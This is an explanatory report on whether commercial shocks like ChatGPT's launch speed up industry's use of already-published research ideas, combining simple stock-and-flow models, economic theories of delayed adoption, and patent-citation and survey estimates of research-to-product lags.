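# Did ChatGPT and earlier commercial shocks speed up the use of known research ideas?

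## What do lag, slack and commercial shock mean?

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the trainable mathematical functions behind most current AI. Eight researchers working at Google published it in June 2017. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a transformer, more than five years later, on 30 November 2022. In the history of technology, years often pass before a firm builds a product on a published idea. Occasionally a commercial success changes the outlook for a whole industry within weeks, as ChatGPT did. Whether such successes shorten the wait before firms use other published ideas depends a good deal on what causes the wait.

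Before 2017 the leading translation programs were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the step before, so engineers cannot split the work on a single sentence among many processors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed this dependence with a network called the transformer. A transformer gives each word three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and uses the weighted sum of the values to build a new representation of the word. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", a large weight can link "it" to "dog". The network does this for all words at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. The larger of the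 paper's two main translation models trained in 3.5 days on eight GPUs. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations.

Much of the following five years went into making such models bigger. The usual measure of this growth is training compute. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, defines it as the number of floating-point operations needed to train the final version of a system. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division (Our World in Data, 2025). The count measures total work, so a hundred chips running for a day give the same figure as one such chip running for a hundred days.

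The large 2017 translation model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³. *Compute FLOPs*, an unsigned web explainer, gets that figure by multiplying 6 operations by 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times the compute of the translation model, and training it on the eight GPUs used in 2017 would have taken about 130 years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for the later model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

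Compute explains only part of the wait, because OpenAI had most of what it needed for ChatGPT some time before the launch. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) reports that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as an earlier model, InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. People ranked several answers to the same message, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and further training made the chatbot favour answers that would rank high. The underlying model came from a series that finished training in early 2022. Google also had chatbots that it had not released to the public. The five years therefore include some time before a product like ChatGPT was feasible and some time, harder to measure, when it was feasible but nobody had released one.

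### The terms

The *lag* of an idea is the time between its first publication and its first use in an industrial product or process. The transformer's lag was about three years at most, because it was published in 2017 and OpenAI deployed GPT-3, which is a transformer, in 2020. Measuring to ChatGPT, the transformer's famous use, would give five years. Famous uses are bad endpoints because they overstate the lag of the ideas that everyone remembers.

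*Slack* is the stock of published ideas that firms could profitably use with the inputs available, but do not yet use. An idea that needs chips nobody can make is not slack, however old it is, and neither is one that works but would lose money. The transformer was slack for translation almost as soon as it appeared, since eight GPUs were enough. It became slack as a basis for GPT-3 only when somebody could assemble the computing power. Slack is the part consisting of ideas in what AI forecasters often call an *overhang*, which is unused capacity of any kind (hardware, money or ideas) that could allow a sudden jump in progress.

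A *commercial shock* is a sudden event that changes what firms expect to earn from a technology, such as a successful launch, a price jump or a new purchase guarantee. ChatGPT fits the definition fairly well because it brought little new science with it. OpenAI released it as a free research preview to gather feedback, and it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Methods in the field were much the same in December 2022 as in November, but expectations of demand had changed.

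An idea can be profitable to use before firms know it. If customers would have paid for a chatbot in 2021 and firms did not know it, the ideas behind it were already slack, and ChatGPT's launch revealed an existing opportunity. By contrast, a government that promises to buy a vaccine makes unprofitable ideas profitable, which adds to the slack before anyone can draw on it.

The *take-up rate* is the share of unused ideas that industry begins to use each year. If 72 usable ideas are unused at the start of the year and firms begin using 12 of them that year, the take-up rate is one sixth.

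### What a launch can change

A successful launch may draw students and money into a field, leading to new ideas. It may also push firms to use ideas that are already in print, or spread a finished product among more customers. People tend to call all three effects "faster progress", but each can occur without the others. For example, a company can sign up a hundred million users for a chatbot without using any previously unused idea.

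Much of the economic literature on delay is about how finished technologies spread. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), for example, estimates an average adoption lag of 42 years for 25 major technologies in 139 countries. That lag ends when a technology arrives in a particular country, which may be long after a firm elsewhere first sold it. The study separately estimates intensity of use, which averages 47 percent of the Western level in non-Western countries. This report asks whether a commercial shock shortens the time between an idea's publication in a journal and its first product anywhere, which neither figure measures.

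The path from paper to product can also start in a company, as it did with the transformer. In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) compared papers on language processing by academics and company researchers from 2000 to 2022, looking at the methods, tools, datasets and measures each group wrote about. The two groups gradually grew more alike, and did so much faster from 2018. Over half of the citations in company papers still went to academic work, though the share going to industry's own work had risen since 2013. A lag therefore has to be measured from publication, whoever the author was. The convergence was well under way four years before ChatGPT, which makes it hard to credit ChatGPT with bringing research and industry together. But papers show only what companies study, and a company can study a method for years without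 putting it in a product.

### A stock of unused ideas

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, distinguished the technology that firms use from the "theoretical" level they would use if know-how spread instantly. In their simpler model, practice trails theory by a fixed number of years, which depends only on how educated the managers are. They were dissatisfied with this model because it unreasonably assumes that the delay has nothing to do with how profitable the unused techniques are. In their other model, firms close a certain fraction of the gap each year. The gap settles at a steady size, which is wider if new knowledge arrives faster and narrower if firms close a larger fraction each year.

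The same reasoning works for a simple count of ideas. If g ideas become usable each year and the unused stock S has a yearly take-up rate of r, then rS ideas leave the stock each year and it changes by g − rS. The stock stops changing when the two flows are equal, at S = g/r. If every unused idea has the same chance of being taken up, the average wait is 1/r years.

If g = 12 and r = 1/6, the stock settles at 72 ideas, firms begin to use 12 a year, and an idea waits six years on average. Suppose a commercial shock then doubles the take-up rate to 1/3 and changes nothing else. The stock is still 72 just after the shock, so yearly uses jump from 12 to 24. Only 12 new ideas arrive each year, so the stock falls towards 36. The yearly number of uses t years after the shock is 12 + 12e^(−t/3), which is about 16.4 after three years and eventually returns to 12. The lasting gains are an average wait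 of three years instead of six and a one-time total of 36 extra uses, equal to the fall in the stock.

Suppose instead that the shock doubles the supply of new ideas to 24 a year and leaves the take-up rate at 1/6. The number of uses per year does not change at first, because the stock has not yet grown. It then rises towards 24, following 24 − 12e^(−t/6). The stock grows towards 144, and the average wait stays at six years.

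| Years after the shock | Uses per year, take-up doubled | Unused stock, take-up doubled | Uses per year, supply doubled | Unused stock, supply doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 12 | 72 | 12 | 72 |
| 0 | 24 | 72 | 12 | 72 |
| 1 | 20.6 | 61.8 | 13.8 | 83.1 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 49.2 | 16.7 | 100.3 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 40.9 | 19.6 | 117.5 |
| 10 | 12.4 | 37.3 | 21.7 | 130.4 |

Released slack makes uses jump and then fade, while more ideas make them climb slowly. Comparing one year after the shock with the year before it may not be enough to distinguish the two cases. Three years after the shock, they have almost the same number of uses, 16.4 and 16.7, and both show a rise of nearly 40 percent from the year before the shock. But uses are falling in the first case and rising in the second, and the stock also moves in opposite directions.

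If the take-up rate and the supply of new ideas both double, uses jump to 24 a year and stay there, while the stock remains at 72. A jump that does not fade would point to faster take-up combined with a larger supply. If a purchase guarantee suddenly makes 72 shelved ideas profitable, uses again jump to 24 a year and then fade, more slowly this time. The take-up rate has not changed, so new ideas wait as long as before. This is still a release of slack, but the guarantee also created that slack.

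In the early years, the age of the ideas in new products is a poor guide to whether firms are taking up ideas faster. The *forward lag* is the time from a set of papers to their first use, counting the papers that nobody has used yet. The *backward lag* is the age of the papers that a product or patent draws on. When the take-up rate doubles, the expected forward lag of a new paper halves at once. But firms are still working through the old stock of ideas, so the ideas entering products are still six years old on average at the start, and 5.4 years old after three years. When supply doubles and take-up stays the same, the added new ideas lower the average age to 4.7 years after three years, before it gradually returns to six. For about the first five years, the backward lag therefore shortens more when only supply has doubled than when firms have sped up.

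The model is crude. Firms probably use the best ideas first, in which case the value of the ideas used would fall faster after the jump than their number. Firms also need time to hire engineers and build things, so a real jump would look more like a hump, arriving some months or years after the shock. Some ideas become obsolete and leave the stock before anyone uses them.

The inflow g also counts ideas that become *usable* in a given year, even if they were published earlier. Money from a commercial shock can buy computing power, which makes older ideas usable. Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 came out, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the shock made a 2019 idea affordable in 2023, it would have shortened that idea's lag, even if firms were no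 quicker than before to adopt ideas they could already use.

### Comparing one group with another

Even a perfect record of yearly uses would not show what ChatGPT caused, because nobody can observe the years after 2022 without it. Economists often handle this problem with *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) gives the classic example. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum wage from 4.25 to 5.05 dollars an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment in fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border. If they had studied only New Jersey, they could not have separated the effect of the wage from other changes at the time, such as a change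 in the general economy. Eastern Pennsylvania had a similar labour market and went through most of the same changes. Card and Krueger found that the higher wage had no effect on the number of employees.

For example, firms in a field close to chatbots might begin to use 12 published ideas per year before the launch and 24 per year after it, while in a field far from chatbots the number goes from 10 to 14. The first field gained 12 and the second gained 4, so the estimated effect of the launch is 8 ideas per year. This assumes that both fields would have gained the same number without the launch. If they would instead have grown by the same percentage, the field close to chatbots would have reached 16.8 without the launch, and the estimate falls to 7.2.

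Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption, and they usually support it by showing that the groups moved together before the event. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that this check cannot prove the assumption, since two groups may move in parallel for years and then diverge for reasons unconnected with the event. Many other developments after November 2022 could have caused such a divergence. GPT-4, for example, followed ChatGPT within four months, affected the same fields, and was a technical advance as well as a commercial one.

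It is also hard to find a field that the launch of ChatGPT did not affect. If engineers moved from robotics into chatbots, robotics would take up fewer ideas, and comparing the two fields would overstate the launch's effect. If the launch encouraged robotics firms too, the comparison would understate it. Better data on chatbots cannot remove either error, because both come from the comparison group. Year-by-year figures for each field would at least show whether a jump faded or a climb continued, which before-and-after averages would hide.

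## Why do known ideas wait, and how could a shock release them?

Economists have given different reasons why a firm might leave a usable idea unused. The firm may be holding a finished invention until customers have more to spend, avoiding the cost of development, or protecting sales of an older product. It may also lack money, chips or engineers, or hope that a competitor will test the market first. A launch like ChatGPT's would quickly remove some of these obstacles but have little effect on others.

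### Holding an invention for the boom

*Implementation Cycles* (Shleifer, 1986) describes a model economy in which firms in different industries invent at different times but bring their inventions to market together. Each invention reduces the labour needed to make a good. The firm that uses it becomes the only supplier in its industry and earns a large profit for one period, until imitators copy the invention and the profit disappears. Because the profit lasts only one period, the firm prefers to introduce its invention when customers are spending freely.

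Profits are part of people's income, so customers spend more when many firms launch at once. Firms' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. If firms expect a boom in the fourth period, they hold their inventions until then, and the joint launch produces the boom. If each firm expects the others to launch immediately, it has no boom to wait for and launches immediately too.

Scaramozzino and Vulkan (1999), in *Noisy Implementation Cycles and the Informational Role of Policy*, restate the condition under which waiting pays:

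ρ^(T−1) × (1 − nTm)^(γ−1) > 1

T is the number of periods from one boom to the next, n is the number of firms that invent in each period, and m is the share of national income that one launching firm earns as profit. The discount factor ρ is slightly below one, so later profits count for less. γ sets how much interest rates rise when people expect to be richer, and waiting can be profitable only if γ is below one.

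Suppose each period's inventions would earn their owners 5 percent of national income, and booms come every fourth period. Inventions from four periods then earn 20 percent of income in the boom, which raises income to 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times its quiet level. The first firm to invent has to wait three periods for the boom. If ρ is 0.97 and γ is 0.5, the left side is about 0.913 × 1.118 = 1.02, so waiting is worth 2 percent more than launching at once. If ρ is 0.96, the left side falls to 0.99 and the firm launches at once.

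Scaramozzino and Vulkan found that waiting breaks down even more easily when firms are slightly unsure how productive the new inventions are. In their model, each firm has its own estimate. Firms with high estimates launch at once, and waiting is worthwhile only if more than half of the other firms wait too. A firm whose estimate is right at the border between waiting and launching expects at most half of the others to have lower estimates and therefore wait. That is too few, so it launches. The border then moves down to the firm with the next-lower estimate, which reasons the same way, until no firm waits.

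In this model, a boom shortens the wait when it arrives, but a public announcement that one is coming can make firms wait again, because every firm knows that all the others heard it. A policy such as a purchase guarantee that begins in three years might therefore persuade firms to hold back products that are ready now.

*Co-movement, Capital and Contracts* (Francois and Lloyd-Ellis, 2003) further criticizes Shleifer's model for allowing so many outcomes that it predicts little, for simply assuming costless imitation, and for having slowdowns but no real downturns. Shleifer's model also fails if firms can store goods, since they would produce cheaply before the boom and sell during it. In Francois and Lloyd-Ellis's version, profits end because a better invention comes along, and cycles survive even when firms can store goods.

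A more basic problem is that Francois and Lloyd-Ellis assume an invention stays private until its owner uses it, and Shleifer's theory needs a similar assumption. Anyone can read a journal article, so a firm that waits for the boom to use a published method may find that a rival has already used it. The theories fit better where a firm has built a product on a published idea and kept the product in the laboratory. Even then, ChatGPT did not raise national income within weeks, so the theories would have to apply to expected spending on AI products instead of spending in general.

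If firms were holding inventions for a boom, launches would bunch in several industries even though the inventions had arrived steadily. Inventions made just before the boom would also have the shortest waits. In the four-period example, inventions wait three, two, one and zero periods, and then the pattern repeats. Such a boom releases the waiting inventions but doesn't make firms launch later ones any faster.

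### Paying to put ideas into use

Most published ideas need engineers, trials and several failed versions before they work in a product. Comin and Gertler (2003), in *Medium Term Business Cycles*, put this cost into a model of the whole economy. If Z is the number of technologies that somebody has invented and A is the number in use, then Z − A is the unused stock. The number in use a year later is

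A(next year) = φA + λφ(Z − A)

where φ is the share of technologies that survive the year without becoming obsolete, and λ is the take-up rate. The equation resembles the stock-and-flow arithmetic of the previous section, except that the take-up rate now depends on what firms spend.

More spending on adoption raises the take-up rate, λ, with diminishing returns. Firms spend until the last dollar brings in one expected dollar. Their gain from adoption is the difference in value between a technology in use and one still on the shelf. A boom widens that difference because a technology in use earns the higher profits immediately, so firms spend more and λ rises. In the model, firms also learn from each other's adoption, so part of the increase comes from earlier adoption by other firms.

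Comin and Gertler set λ, the yearly chance that a technology is adopted, at 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years. They set φ, the yearly chance that it does not become obsolete, at 0.97. They estimate that 10 percent more spending on adoption raises λ by about 9 percent, which would cut the average wait to roughly 9.2 years. If the same relation held for large changes, doubling the spending would cut the wait to about 5.4 years and reduce the share of technologies that become obsolete before anyone adopts them from about 24 percent to about 14 percent.

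These numbers are uncertain. The take-up rate of 0.1 comes from studies in which the median wait was between 8.2 and 12.5 years, and Comin and Gertler assume that the average is not very different. But in their equation, a steady 10 percent chance of take-up each year gives an average wait of ten years and a median of less than seven, so medians of 8.2 to 12.5 years would mean averages of roughly 12 to 18. The effect of spending is even less certain. It comes from a simple regression of the fall in the price of capital goods on the development costs of the firms that make them, with nothing else controlled for, and Comin and Gertler call it crude. The model gives good reason to expect the wait to shorten somewhat after a shock, but little guidance on how much.

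There is better evidence that adoption rises and falls with the economy. Comin and Gertler cite their earlier work on 22 technologies in post-war Britain, which found that adoption was faster in good times. *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues, 2018) follows the same technologies over time and also finds that their spread is highly cyclical. The published version attributes a significant fraction of the fall in productivity after the Great Recession to firms developing and adopting less technology.

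If a commercial shock works this way, development budgets and hiring should rise before the number of new uses does. Waits should shorten for both old and new ideas, but only while the spending lasts. In the model, a boom also raises research spending, which increases the supply of ideas, so a lasting jump in uses would be consistent with the model too.

### Protecting an older product

A firm with the idea, the money and the engineers may still choose not to build a new product, because it would take customers from the old one. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) makes the classic argument. It compares a monopolist with an inventor who licenses a cheaper production method to a competitive industry. Suppose the monopolist earns P before the invention and P′ after it. It gains only P′ − P from inventing, because the new profits replace the old ones.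 If the invention cuts costs far enough, the outside inventor can collect all of P′. If P is 80 million dollars and P′ is 100 million, the monopolist gains 20 million and the outsider 100 million. Economists now call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

For smaller improvements, the outside inventor still gains more than the monopolist, but the difference is smaller. The inventor can then charge at most the saving per unit, and earns it on every unit the competitive industry sells. The monopolist charges a higher price and sells fewer units, so the same saving is worth less to it.

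Arrow's argument is about the incentive to invent, so it needs a further step to explain why a firm would delay a product it already has. Suppose an incumbent earns 80 million a year and would earn 100 million if it also sold the new product, before paying the 25 million a year needed to run it. Launching would add 20 million in earnings and cost 25 million, so the incumbent doesn't launch. If a rival then launches something similar, the incumbent loses much of the profit that made delay worthwhile. Its old product now earns only 30 million a year, but it could earn 60 million by adding the new one. Launching now adds 30 million for the same 25 million, so the incumbent launches, although it is much poorer than before.

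The replacement effect explains the wait only if the incumbent felt safe from new competitors. Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market, and he treated a temporary monopoly open to new firms as closer to competition. Newcomers with no old profits to protect can use a published idea, and one of them should do so unless something else prevents it, such as the cost of computing power. So the replacement effect can explain why Google or another large incumbent waited, but it cannot on its own explain why a whole industry did.

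Arrow's ranking, which concerned cheaper ways of making an existing good, may not hold for new products either. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate when the invention is a new product sold alongside the old one. In one of the paper's models, this happens when the new product is of higher quality and the monopolist is compared with a duopoly in which a different firm sells the old product. The monopolist can set the two prices together, which competing firms cannot do.

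If the replacement effect explains the delay, firms with the most existing profit at risk should be slow to use an idea before the shock and unusually fast afterwards, because they have already done much of the work. Start-ups should show no comparable change. A fast response could also just mean that the incumbent is large and can hire quickly, so evidence that it had a working prototype before its rival's launch would strengthen the case considerably.

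### Money for risky experiments

Start-ups have no old products to protect, but they depend on investors. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, usually pay in stages so that they can stop if an early test fails. Suppose a first test costs 1 million dollars and has a one in ten chance of success. If it succeeds, the company can spend another 9 million and become worth 40 million. If the second round of funding is certain, the expected profit is 0.1 × (40 − 9) − 1, or 2.1 million. If there is only a one in four chance that anyone will provide it, the same idea with the same customers has an expected loss of about 0.2 million.

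Paying the whole 10 million at the start does not solve the problem if the start-up will spend it whatever the test shows, because the expected result is then a loss of 6 million. In their work on financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that fear of a later funding shortage therefore does the most harm to innovative ventures, where the option to stop is worth most. They suggest that extremely novel technologies may need a "hot" market, with plentiful capital, to get through their early period.

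The data fit this fairly well. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* that start-ups first funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public had higher first-day valuations, more patents, and more citations to those patents. If hot markets only attracted careless investors, we would expect more failures but not better successes. The shift towards riskier start-ups was also strongest among the most experienced venture capitalists. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets the usual projects still get funded, and more radical ones do too.

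Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that the extra capital caused part of the shift. Its effect is hard to separate from that of better opportunities, because investors also bring more money when a field looks promising. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews work suggesting that a boom can change which firms get funded even when the opportunities are the same. None of this work measures how old the ideas in those start-ups were. A patent requires something new, so the extra patents may reflect new inventions as much as the use of ideas from old papers.

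If a shock works by making funding cheaper, new companies' outcomes should vary more, with more failures and more very large successes. Unusual ideas should gain more than safe ones, because investors would have funded the safe ones anyway. Large companies that pay for research out of their own profits should change less. Experimentation should fall sharply if the funding dries up.

### Missing hardware, data and staff

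Money does not help immediately when a necessary input is scarce. A method may need a particular kind of chip, a large collection of text and people who know how to train the model, and having only two of the three may be useless. A shock that leads somebody to supply the missing input therefore first adds to the slack, by making the method usable, and firms start to draw on it later.

Some inputs are too expensive for one user but affordable when several share the cost. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) gives the example of a railroad. Each firm that invests and uses the line helps to cover its fixed cost, which makes the line more worthwhile for firms in other industries. Suppose a data centre costs 100 million dollars and is worth 30 million to each firm that would use it. It is then worth building for four firms but not for three. A successful launch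 that convinces the fourth firm could therefore get the data centre built, which could also help ideas that have little to do with the original product.

Skilled people are harder to add quickly. In regressions covering 23 developed countries, Stokey (2018) reports that earlier adoption of new technologies went with more human capital (education and skills), higher income per head and greater openness. This is consistent with a shortage of skills delaying adoption, but countries with well-educated workers differ in many other ways, and much of the data on individual technologies is missing. In the short run, a company that needs experienced engineers will mostly hire them from other companies, which may delay the ideas those companies would have used.

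If a shock releases known ideas by bringing in more chips, data or staff, new uses should follow the arrival of those inputs, perhaps by months or years, and should mostly involve ideas that need them. Use of a method that needs only an ordinary computer should not change. Prices and salaries should rise first, because demand can jump in a week and supply takes longer to grow.

### Letting somebody else go first

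Firms often do not know whether a product will work or whether anyone will pay for it. Suppose several firms give a new kind of chatbot a 40 percent chance of success. The first firm to launch would earn 100 million dollars if it succeeded and lose 40 million if it failed. Launching first has an expected profit of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 40, or 16 million, so it is worth doing. But a firm that lets a rival go first can avoid the loss by launching only if the rival succeeds. Even if the second firm would earn only 60 million, its expected profit from waiting is 0.4 × 60, or 24 million. Each firm would prefer to be second, so they can all wait for a long time.

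A rival's launch ends this waiting at once. It proves that something works or sells, and other firms act on the proof, which is called the *demonstration effect*. Arrow observed in 1962 that anyone who uses information productively reveals at least part of it, and that employees who change jobs carry more of it to other firms. The firm that goes first therefore pays for a test whose result everybody can see, so too few firms want to go first. OpenAI made the test fairly cheap for itself by releasing ChatGPT as a research preview.

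The effect of a launch also depends on what kind of evidence it provides. Many paying customers are direct evidence of demand. Free users are weaker evidence, since they show that people want the product but not that they will pay what it costs to run. A rival's decision to invest is weaker still, because it shows only that the rival believes in the technology. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who cannot observe the quality of a new technology and judge it partly by how much others invest. If they start out too optimistic about a poor technology, they invest heavily, mistake the high investment for evidence that the technology is good, and invest still more, until the boom turns into a bust.

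A real demonstration should therefore produce a quick but narrow response. Products close to the one that succeeded should appear first, and the use of unrelated ideas should change little. Both start-ups and incumbents should respond, which helps distinguish the demonstration effect from the replacement effect. Herding would look much the same for the first year or two, but later the products that firms launched because others were launching would fail to find customers.

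### Do slumps or booms bring stored inventions out?

Nearly all these explanations suggest that firms use more of the stock of known ideas in good times. The German economist Gerhard Mensch argued the opposite in the 1970s, in a book published in English as *Stalemate in Technology*. He collected dates for important inventions and their first commercial uses, and found that the first uses clustered in depressions, including the 1930s. He argued that firms in prosperous times do well enough by improving existing products. When those products stop earning, firms become desperate enough to try something radical from the stock of unused inventions. This is similar to Arrow's reasoning, because a slump reduces the old profits that a new product would replace.

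Christopher Freeman, John Clark and Luc Soete of the University of Sussex disputed Mensch's data and explanation in *Unemployment and Technical Innovation* (1982). They objected to how he chose and dated his cases. A list of a few dozen major innovations depends heavily on what the compiler counts as major, and on whether "first use" means a trial, a first sale or a working factory. Because the 1930s contained both a collapse and a recovery, moving a date by three years can shift an innovation from the slump to the upswing. Freeman, Clark and Soete linked clusters of innovations to growing demand and to diffusion, in which early successes attract imitators who add related innovations.

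Freeman, Clark and Soete had better evidence than Mensch, particularly on diffusion. The later British data and the panel data of Anzoategui and colleagues both show technologies spreading faster in good times. Neither settles when firms *first* use an idea, which was Mensch's question, and post-war Britain had no depression like that of the 1930s. A slump may still push some firms into using an old invention. But it also cuts the budgets most firms would need to do so, and evidence from venture capital suggests that the most radical projects lose funding first.

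| Explanation | What the shock changes | Observable trace |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hold inventions for a boom | Expected spending by customers | Launches bunch across industries; later inventions have shorter waits |
| Adoption is expensive | The return on adoption spending | Development budgets and hiring rise before uses; old and new ideas both benefit |
| Incumbents protect old profits | The profits that delay preserves | Incumbents with working prototypes launch soon after a rival |
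| Investors fear a later shortage of money | The supply of capital | More start-ups fail, and more succeed on a very large scale |
| Hardware, data or staff are missing | Investment in the scarce input | Prices and salaries rise first; uses follow once the input arrives |
| Nobody knows whether the product will sell | Beliefs about demand and feasibility | Incumbents and start-ups quickly launch similar products |

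## How long does research usually take to reach industry?

Researchers have mostly measured the delay between research and its use in industry by asking firms about their products or by looking up which papers patents cite. Their estimates range from about three years to more than ten. Much of the difference comes from the studies using different start and end points, so comparing one study's figure from before a commercial shock with another's from after it can't show whether the shock shortened the delay.

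### From a finding to a product

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed 76 large American firms in seven industries, including drugs, metals and information processing. He asked their research executives which of the products and processes the firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. About 11 percent of new products and 9 percent of new processes met this test. For these innovations, an average of about seven years passed between the academic finding and the first commercial introduction. The average was 6.4 years for innovations that academic research had helped very substantially without being indispensable.

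If a product needed several findings, Mansfield measured the lag from the last one. His figure is therefore fairly close to how long an idea goes unused once the science is complete, although a firm may still have lacked money or equipment. He dated each finding to the year researchers obtained it, usually somewhat before they published it, so the lag from publication would be a little shorter than seven years.

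Mansfield counted only research done within 15 years of the product. That limit could be a serious problem, because lags spread evenly between zero and 15 years would average 7.5, which is close to what he found. But an earlier study he cites, of innovations from 1953 to 1973, had no such limit and found an average of 7.2 years for innovations based on academic research. The two samples differ in other ways, and some of Mansfield's executives could only guess at the dates. Still, seven years is probably a reasonable figure for American manufacturing at the time.

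The wait was longer in bigger firms. In Mansfield's regression, each additional billion dollars in yearly sales was associated with 0.38 more years of waiting. A firm with 1 billion dollars in sales would take about 6.1 years and one with 10 billion about 9.5, with longer waits for metals firms. Mansfield suggests that development often takes longer in large firms and that some small firms exist to commercialize academic research. The pattern also fits the replacement effect, since large firms tend to have more existing profits to protect, but the regression can't separate the two explanations.

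### From a paper to a patent

Few researchers have repeated this kind of survey, which takes a lot of work and depends on executives' memories. Most later studies use patents instead. Applicants have to disclose relevant earlier work, including scientific papers, and patent examiners add more. These citations give researchers millions of dated links between science and technology. But a patent only shows that somebody has claimed an invention, and many patented inventions never become products.

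The shortest estimate comes from Europe's main public funder of basic research. The European Research Council's *Assessing the Influence ERC funded Research Patented Inventions* (2023) covers 6,671 of the council's projects, the 172,683 papers that came out of them, and 34,513 patent applications that cite those papers. On average, applicants filed 3.69 years after the cited paper appeared. (Another passage gives 3.07 years for what seems to be the same quantity.)

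*The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) used a much larger sample of 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers. When a patent cited a paper directly, the paper was about 6.7 years old on average. Most papers connected to a patent are connected only indirectly, through other papers. Computer science was among the fields closest to patents, and mathematics was the furthest.

*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) traces these indirect connections forward from papers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). For each paper, it looks for the patent that is the fewest citations away, and it found such a patent for 360,419 papers. The median route had three steps, with a patent citing a paper that cited another paper that cited the NSF-funded one. Three-step routes took eight years on average from the NSF-funded paper to the patent application.

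The eight-year lag may not apply to the original idea. Suppose a chemist discovers a reaction, a second group makes it work at room temperature, and a third uses it to build a sensor. The patent on the sensor may depend on all three papers, but only the last one described something a firm could use. For most of those eight years, researchers were still doing the work needed to make the original reaction useful, so it was not slack.

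*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams and Clemmons, 2013) found an average lag of six years between a scientific paper and the papers that cite it, in data from 1981 to 1999. The lag was longer for complex papers and shorter where firms did more research. A chain of three citations with the average lag would take 18 years, more than twice as long as Esposito's typical route. His typical route is probably shorter in part because his data ended before slower routes had reached a patent.

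### Papers that are still waiting

When Esposito's data ended in 2021, another 194,452 NSF-funded papers had no link to a patent. Some never will, and others just need more time. He estimated how many would eventually be linked by comparing each paper's age with the ages at which earlier papers were linked, and kept 100,899 of them. An average of only the papers already linked leaves these out, and their waits will tend to be long. Missing data of this kind, where some ideas have not been used by the time the study ends, is called *right-censoring*.

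Much of the reason the European Research Council's figure is low is probably right-censoring, meaning that the data end before some citations could appear. The council's first projects in the sample started in 2008, and papers came out an average of 3.7 years after a project started. The patent data are from autumn 2021, and patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months. The data could therefore include citations to a 2014 paper only from applications filed by about early 2020. If a firm used that paper nine years after publication, its patent could not be in the data. Patents had cited at least one paper from 58 percent of the projects that started in 2008, but from only 26 percent of those that started in 2016.

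The effect on the average can be very large. Suppose firms take up papers at a steady rate and the true average wait is ten years. If researchers follow every paper for six years and average only the waits that have ended, they get 2.7 years. If the true average is five years, they get 2.4. Halving the true average shortens the measured one by less than four months, because nearly all of the difference is in the papers firms haven't taken up by year six, which the measured average leaves out.

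The share of papers used within a fixed time is much more informative. In the same example, firms use 45 percent of papers within six years if the true average wait is ten years, and 70 percent if it is five. Researchers can compare these shares for older and newer papers if they follow both groups for the same number of years.

In practice the shares are much lower, since most papers never lead to a patent. The European Research Council found that patents had cited 7.45 percent of its papers, and it mentions studies that found 3 to 4 percent across all scientific disciplines. An average lag therefore covers only the few papers that patents cite and doesn't measure how long a typical paper waits.

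*World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, puts the average time before a scientific article receives its *first* patent citation at ten years. This is longer than the figures from Ahmadpoor and Jones and the European Research Council, which is surprising because we would expect first citations to come sooner than citations in general. One likely reason is that patents cite a few important papers many times. Suppose one paper gets its first citation after two years and 50 more soon afterwards, while another gets its only citation after 18 years. The average wait for a first citation is then ten years, but the average over all citations is close to two.

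### Computing research

The lag seems to be longer than average in human-computer interaction, the part of computer science that deals with how people use computers and includes touch screens and other input devices. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 23,432 papers from four leading conferences in the field between 1980 and 2018 and found 30,660 American patents that cited them. The cited papers were 10.5 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. The median age rose from around five years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 years in 2014.

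These figures overstate the wait for a first use. Cao and colleagues counted every citation, so a well-known old paper adds a longer lag each time somebody cites it. For example, an Apple patent on touch-screen interfaces, issued in August 2012, cites a 1985 paper about a multi-touch tablet. The lag is 27 years, but Apple had been selling the iPhone since 2007.

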